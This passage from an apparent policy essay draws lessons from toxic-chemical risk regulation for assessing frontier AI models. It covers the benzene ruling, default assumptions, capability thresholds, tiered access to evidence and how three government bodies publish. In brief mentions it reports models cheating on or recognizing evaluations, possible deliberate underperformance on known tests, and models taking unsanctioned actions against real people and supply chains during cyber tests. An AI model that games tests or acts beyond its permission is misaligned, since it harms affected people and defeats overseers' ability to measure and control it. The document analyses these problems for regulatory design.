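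The Supreme Court struck down the new limit by five votes to four. In *Industrial Union Department, AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Institute*, Stevens (1980) wrote for four of the five justices in the majority that the law requires safe workplaces, not risk-free ones. OSHA therefore had to find that the current limit left a "significant risk" before tightening it. The fifth justice, Rehnquist, voted against the rule because he thought Congress had given OSHA too much power without guidance.

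Stevens wrote that a one-in-a-billion chance of dying from a drink of chlorinated water clearly would not be "significant," but a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying from regularly breathing gasoline vapors might well be. OSHA had to show that a significant risk was more likely than not, but it did not have to calculate exact odds. It could also lean toward overprotection if reputable scientists supported its assumptions.

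OSHA might have met that test with its opponents' figures. An industry witness estimated that exposure at current levels would kill at most two people every six years among about 30,000 workers. Over a 45-year working life, that comes to at most 15 deaths, or one worker in 2,000, which is half the risk that Stevens thought a reasonable person might act on. OSHA rejected the estimate and offered no other, saying the data did not show how the number of illnesses rose with exposure. The appeals court cited that admission when it rejected OSHA's claim that the benefits were "likely to be appreciable".

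Justice Marshall, dissenting, thought the majority had made workers bear the burden of medical uncertainty, and for some years they did. OSHA started again and estimated that about 95 of every 1,000 workers exposed to 10 ppm of benzene for a working lifetime would die of leukemia caused by the exposure. In 1987 it set the limit at 1 ppm, and this time the limit survived. A rough estimate in 1978 might have put the limit in place nine years earlier.

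### Policy choices presented as science

Agencies avoid estimates partly because science often can't supply them. Researchers can count the tumors in mice that breathe a lot of formaldehyde, but they can't measure the effect of a small amount on people. The physicist Alvin Weinberg used the term "trans-science" for scientific questions like this that researchers can't answer. Officials must make an assumption instead, and how cautious to make it is a policy choice.

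Wagner (1995), in *The Science Charade in Toxic Risk Regulation*, argued that agencies routinely present policy choices as if science had dictated them. Some officials do this unknowingly and others deliberately. Judges tend to defer to technical judgments, and the public finds them hard to dispute, so an agency avoids some criticism by hiding a policy choice in technical language.

In the long run this makes rules easier to delay, because opponents attack the science and experts then argue for years about questions that no experiment can settle. Wagner calculated that by 1987 agencies had issued less than 15 percent of the standards they needed under laws that called for scientifically safe levels. Laws that based limits on the available technology produced about three times as many standards in the same length of time. Those limits also need less data, so the charade can't explain the whole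 difference.

Officials can make the same mistake in AI assessments. A test can show that a model completed a simulated cyberattack, but not how many real attacks will follow or whether society should accept them. An official who writes that "testing shows an unacceptable risk" has presented a policy judgment as a test result, and a developer can truthfully reply that the test didn't show this.

Wagner would require agencies to separate science from policy in their explanations and have courts check whether they did so accurately. Agencies can also err by treating a question as policy when the evidence could answer it. Conrad (2003), a lawyer for the American Chemistry Council, named this problem in *The Reverse Science Charade*.

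### Default assumptions

In its 1983 report *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government*, the National Research Council, which advises the federal government on science, recommended that agencies handle these gaps by keeping the assessment of a risk separate from the decision about what to do, and by writing guidelines in advance on which assumptions to use when evidence is missing. A *default assumption* applies in every case until evidence displaces it. For example, EPA assumes that a chemical that causes cancer in animals can cause it in people.

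In its 2009 report, *Science and Decisions*, the council advised EPA to keep its defaults but to state how strong the evidence must be to replace one. It said an alternative should be clearly superior, not just plausible. The council also warned about unwritten assumptions, such as agencies in effect treating untested chemicals as harmless.

A regulator has to drop a default assumption when the evidence against it is good enough. In 1991 EPA decided to disregard certain kidney tumors in male rats because they depend on a protein that people lack. But it stuck to its default for chloroform in drinking water, keeping a goal of zero even though it had concluded that small doses were probably harmless. In 2000 the D.C. Circuit struck down that goal because the statute required EPA to use the best available science.

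OSHA's cancer policy was itself a default, which may seem to count against the idea. But OSHA had never formally adopted the policy, and used it in place of the finding that the law required. Justice Powell, who joined most of Stevens's opinion, would not rule out findings that rested partly on general policies "properly adopted by OSHA". An AI regulator could therefore put its defaults through notice and comment once and cite them in each assessment. That single rulemaking would attract every opponent, and a mistaken default would affect every later assessment, so the list should be short. It might look like this:

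| Gap in the evidence | Possible default | Evidence that would displace it |
|---|---|---|
| Testers limited how much computing power the model could use | A determined attacker could get more out of the model | Scores that stop rising as testers raise the limit |
| The model cheated, or may have recognized the test | A low score is not evidence of safety | A new test in which the records show a genuine attempt |
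| The developer has released the model's weights, the numbers that make it work | Users can remove the safeguards | Tests in which skilled attackers fail to remove them |
| Nobody has tested for a particular dangerous ability | The model is as capable as the most similar model that someone has tested | A direct test |

The top two rows address known problems. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) reported in 2026 that raising the limit on computing power changed the abilities it measured, and that it had found cheating in all of its cyber evaluations. CAISI, the American testing body, already relies on something like the third row. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) noted that people who run an open-weight model on their own computers can get around the model's safeguards, however robust.

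### Expected losses and measured thresholds

The FRONTIER Act's standard, which weighs a model's benefits against its catastrophic risk, would be hard to defend because experts can disagree widely about the risk. Suppose one expert puts the chance that a model causes a $1 billion accident at 1 in 100,000 a year, and another puts it at 1 in 100. The expected loss is the chance multiplied by the damage, or $10,000 a year on the first estimate and $10 million on the second. If the model's benefits are worth $1 million a year, it passes easily on the first estimate and fails badly on the second. The developer would call the high estimate speculative, and its critics would call the low one complacent.

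Averaging the two experts' probabilities doesn't help, because the result depends on the type of average. The ordinary average gives an expected loss of about $5 million, so the model fails. The geometric mean, which forecasters often use for numbers that differ this much, gives about $316,000, so the model passes. Experience wouldn't settle the matter soon either, because both experts expect a clean record at first. The chance of three years without an accident is 99.997 percent on the low estimate and 97 percent on the high one.

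The benefits are just as uncertain, and the developer holds most of the data on them. A popular model might be worth billions of dollars a year, far more than either expected loss, so it would pass even on the high estimate. The test would almost never stop a widely used model unless the possible harm ran to many billions.

A regulator could instead attach duties to a measured ability. A rule might require stronger security for any model that completes a particular simulated attack in at least half of its attempts. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a suitable test, a 32-step attack on a simulated company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, completed it in one of ten attempts. The two best publicly released models completed it in six and seven.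 The rule would apply to those two but not to Kimi K3, and the regulator would not have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe.

Officials would still make a policy choice in picking the attack and the pass mark, but they would make it once, in public, before they knew which companies it would affect. They would also need to give each model more than ten attempts. A model that succeeds 40 percent of the time would reach five or more successes in 37 percent of ten-attempt tests, so a developer whose model scored just over the line could fairly blame chance. The developer could also argue that the simulation exaggerates the danger, since UK AISI and CAISI acknowledge that it has no active defenders. A developer might also train a model to do badly on a known test.

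The federal government has begun to set such a threshold. An executive order of June 2, 2026 told the Treasury and two security agencies to build a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities and to decide what score makes a model a "covered frontier model", according to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* (2026). Developers may then give the government up to 30 days of early access under confidentiality terms (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026). Because this access is voluntary, companies have little reason to sue. If Congress attached binding duties to the threshold, the government would have to defend it in court even though the public could not see it.

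### What the document should contain

Some of the separation Wagner wanted already appears in CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. For each topic, CAISI puts its overall judgment, its own results and the developer's claims in separate boxes. Z.ai said its model's coding ability fell roughly between two recent versions of Anthropic's Claude, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI commented that the model did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on a software test CAISI wrote. A regulator would need one more box, in which a named official, not the testers, explained why the measured ability justified a restriction.

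Each number should come with its uncertainty, as NIST already requires of most of its own measurements. The Kimi K3 assessment explains that its margin is wide because the overall cyber score comes from a single set of 41 tasks. But the usual margin of error covers only chance variation between runs. On the same tasks, CAISI gave GLM-5.2 a score of 21.4 percent, plus or minus 0.9, in its July assessment, while the joint assessment with UK AISI two weeks later gave it 24 percent and did not explain the difference. The test setup may have changed. An opponent in court would use such a gap to challenge the assessment, so a regulator should test several reasonable setups and report the whole range.

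Each assessment also needs a version number and a list of changes. The GLM-5.2 report is dated July 8 but gives Z.ai's market value as of July 17, so CAISI must have edited the text after July 8. The Kimi K3 page shows that the two institutes updated it on August 12 but doesn't list what they changed.

A regulator should also announce in advance what will trigger a revision, such as a new model that scores above the range the regulator has studied, evidence that test questions have leaked, or a serious incident. *OpenAI, Anthropic incident prompts UK evaluation overhaul as AI risk shifts* (MLex, 2026) reports that UK AISI revised its testing protocols after OpenAI and Anthropic models took unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations during its cyber tests in 2026.

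Revising a risk assessment can become a way to delay. EPA began reassessing dioxin in 1991 and did not finish the part on harms other than cancer until 2012. An existing assessment should therefore stay in force until its replacement is complete.

Revising an assessment during a rulemaking could force the agency to take public comments again. The agency could reduce that risk by proposing the test method and pass mark, then running each new model through the same test, so that later scores would only add to the evidence the public had already seen. A court might still require another round of comments if the new scores changed the agency's reasoning.

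A regulator can collect evidence for later versions of its assessment from models below the threshold. Stevens suggested that OSHA could set a benzene limit and still require medical tests of workers exposed to less, to check whether the limit was right. OSHA later found too little evidence of significant risk in cottonseed oil mills to lower the dust limits there, according to a Justice Department brief, but medical experts unanimously recommended health checks for workers, partly to collect better evidence. OSHA required the checks, and the D.C. Circuit upheld them in 1987. An AI regulator could likewise require test results and incident reports from developers whose models it had not yet found dangerous.

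A company that disputes a finding should have one place to take its complaint. Today it can file a request for correction, comment on a proposed rule and petition the agency, all about the same finding. Congress could send all these complaints to one office, require an answer within perhaps 45 days, and keep the assessment and any order based on it in force until then. Companies could still sue over a final rule or order, but only on points they had already raised with that office.

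NIST's requirement to reply point by point to arguments about data is worth copying. Its rule excluding corrections to information that is useful only for a short stated period is not, because the rule could cover most AI test results. A developer that CAISI had wrongly called dangerous would still be harmed for 45 days, so the office should publish the objection beside the disputed finding.

The strictness of peer review should depend on how officials will use the assessment. Under the budget office's rules, the strictest review applies to assessments that could have an impact of more than $500 million in a year or that are novel, controversial or likely to set a precedent. Almost all early AI assessments would be novel or controversial, so they would get this review, which is also the slowest.

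A better scale would require internal review for a test report with no legal effect. An order against one model would need review by two outsiders within days and a fuller review afterward. A rule for the whole industry would need a panel that publishes its criticisms.

The reviewers should also have no stake in the outcome. Wagner (2005), in *The Perils of Relying on Interested Parties to Evaluate Scientific Quality*, warned that when interest groups fight over whether science is good enough, they pick it apart without improving it and further blur the line between science and policy. Many AI experts have worked for AI companies or taken their money, so a regulator will have trouble finding neutral reviewers and should at least publish the reviewers' ties to those companies.

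### Tiered access to the evidence

The government's information-quality guidelines and the 2025 "gold standard" order call for agencies to make influential results reproducible, in addition to review. Full reproducibility is hard to achieve for AI.

Test questions can be dangerous to publish. CAISI uses questions on sensitive biology to check whether models refuse to answer, and it keeps those questions private. Publishing them would show people what to ask, and publishing the models' answers could be worse.

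Publishing a test can also spoil it, because developers train models on text from the internet, which may then include the answers. On a public software test, GLM-5.2 scored 75 percent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 81. On a private test that CAISI wrote, they scored 42 and 78. The tests measure different skills, so leaked answers may not explain the wider gap, but they can be ruled out only for the private test.

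Outsiders often can't get the same model the regulator tested. Anyone can download GLM-5.2 and repeat the public tests. But CAISI ran its capability tests on American models with some of the developers' safeguards switched off, and the public can't use those versions.

A regulator could deal with these problems through *tiered access*, which gives different people different amounts of the evidence:

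- The public would get the method, the overall scores and their uncertainty, some retired questions, and a list of what the agency withheld and why.
- Outside experts bound to secrecy would get the questions, the records of each run and enough access to the model to repeat the tests.
- Judges and the parties' lawyers would get the same material under a court order that forbids them to share it.

The budget office's guidelines leave room for this, since they refer to results that "qualified third parties" can reproduce. But the public would lose some ability to check the government. A journalist or scientist who suspected a mistake could not look for it, and an agency could choose experts likely to agree with it. Developers would see the evidence against their own models, while their critics might not.

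Letting outside groups nominate some of the experts would help. So would guaranteeing that the experts could publish their disagreements, as METR published its own when it reviewed Anthropic. The agency could also release old questions after a fixed time, though by then they would reveal little about current models.

Even a successful confidential check may not satisfy opponents. Politicians still called such research "secret science" after the reanalysis of Harvard's Six Cities study. Congress would also have to write tiered access into the statute, since courts might otherwise treat it as a failure to disclose.

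### How three AI bodies publish in 2026

Three government bodies already assess frontier models, and they differ most in what they let the public see.

| Body | Power over developers | Assessments of named models published in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | Voluntary agreements | American and Chinese models, including Claude Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Kimi K3 |
| CAISI | Voluntary agreements | Chinese models: DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 |
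| EU AI Office | Can demand information, test models and seek fines | Apparently none |

UK AISI is the most open of the three. It publishes unflattering results about companies it works with, including a finding that in simulations GPT-6 Astra attacked software supply chains without permission more often than earlier OpenAI models did. It also published a report on its own testing incident. But it works with developers under memoranda of understanding, so it depends on their goodwill. It can't order a company to do anything, so it has never had to defend an assessment in court.

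CAISI's ability to publish its findings depends on the White House. In June 2026, Republican senator Budd (2026) wrote to two senior officials about reports that the administration had told CAISI to stop publishing. He argued that open results help other researchers and asked the officials to allow publication where possible. One of them, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had helped give the order, according to a Wall Street Journal story that Gizmodo summarized.

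CAISI has published assessments since then, but the ones NIST lists for 2026 are all about Chinese models and include American ones only for comparison. CAISI also signed testing agreements in May with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to ExecutiveGov's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (2026). The government therefore probably knows a good deal about American models that it has not made public.

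The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, is the only one of the three that enforces a law on frontier models. Under the code of practice that accompanies the AI Act, developers give the Office detailed reports on their most capable models and publish summaries only where needed to address the risks. The Act lets the Office test models itself but does not require it to publish the results. Since August 2026 the Commission has also been able to fine developers. EU law requires it to give reasons for a fine, and the company can challenge the fine in the EU's courts, so the public may first learn how the Office judges a model when a company contests a fine.
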